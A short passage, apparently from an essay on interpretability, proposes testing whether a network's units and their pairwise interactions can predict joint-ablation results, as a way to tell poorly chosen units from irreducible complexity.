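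A harder test would be to describe a model's units by their separate effects and pairwise interactions, then predict the results of joint ablations before running them. If the predictions improved as researchers found better units, the failures of additivity would mostly be due to poorly chosen units. If the predictions stayed poor however researchers divided the network, or if larger models required an unmanageable number of interactions, the critics would have good evidence that no list of parts and relations could be short enough to use.
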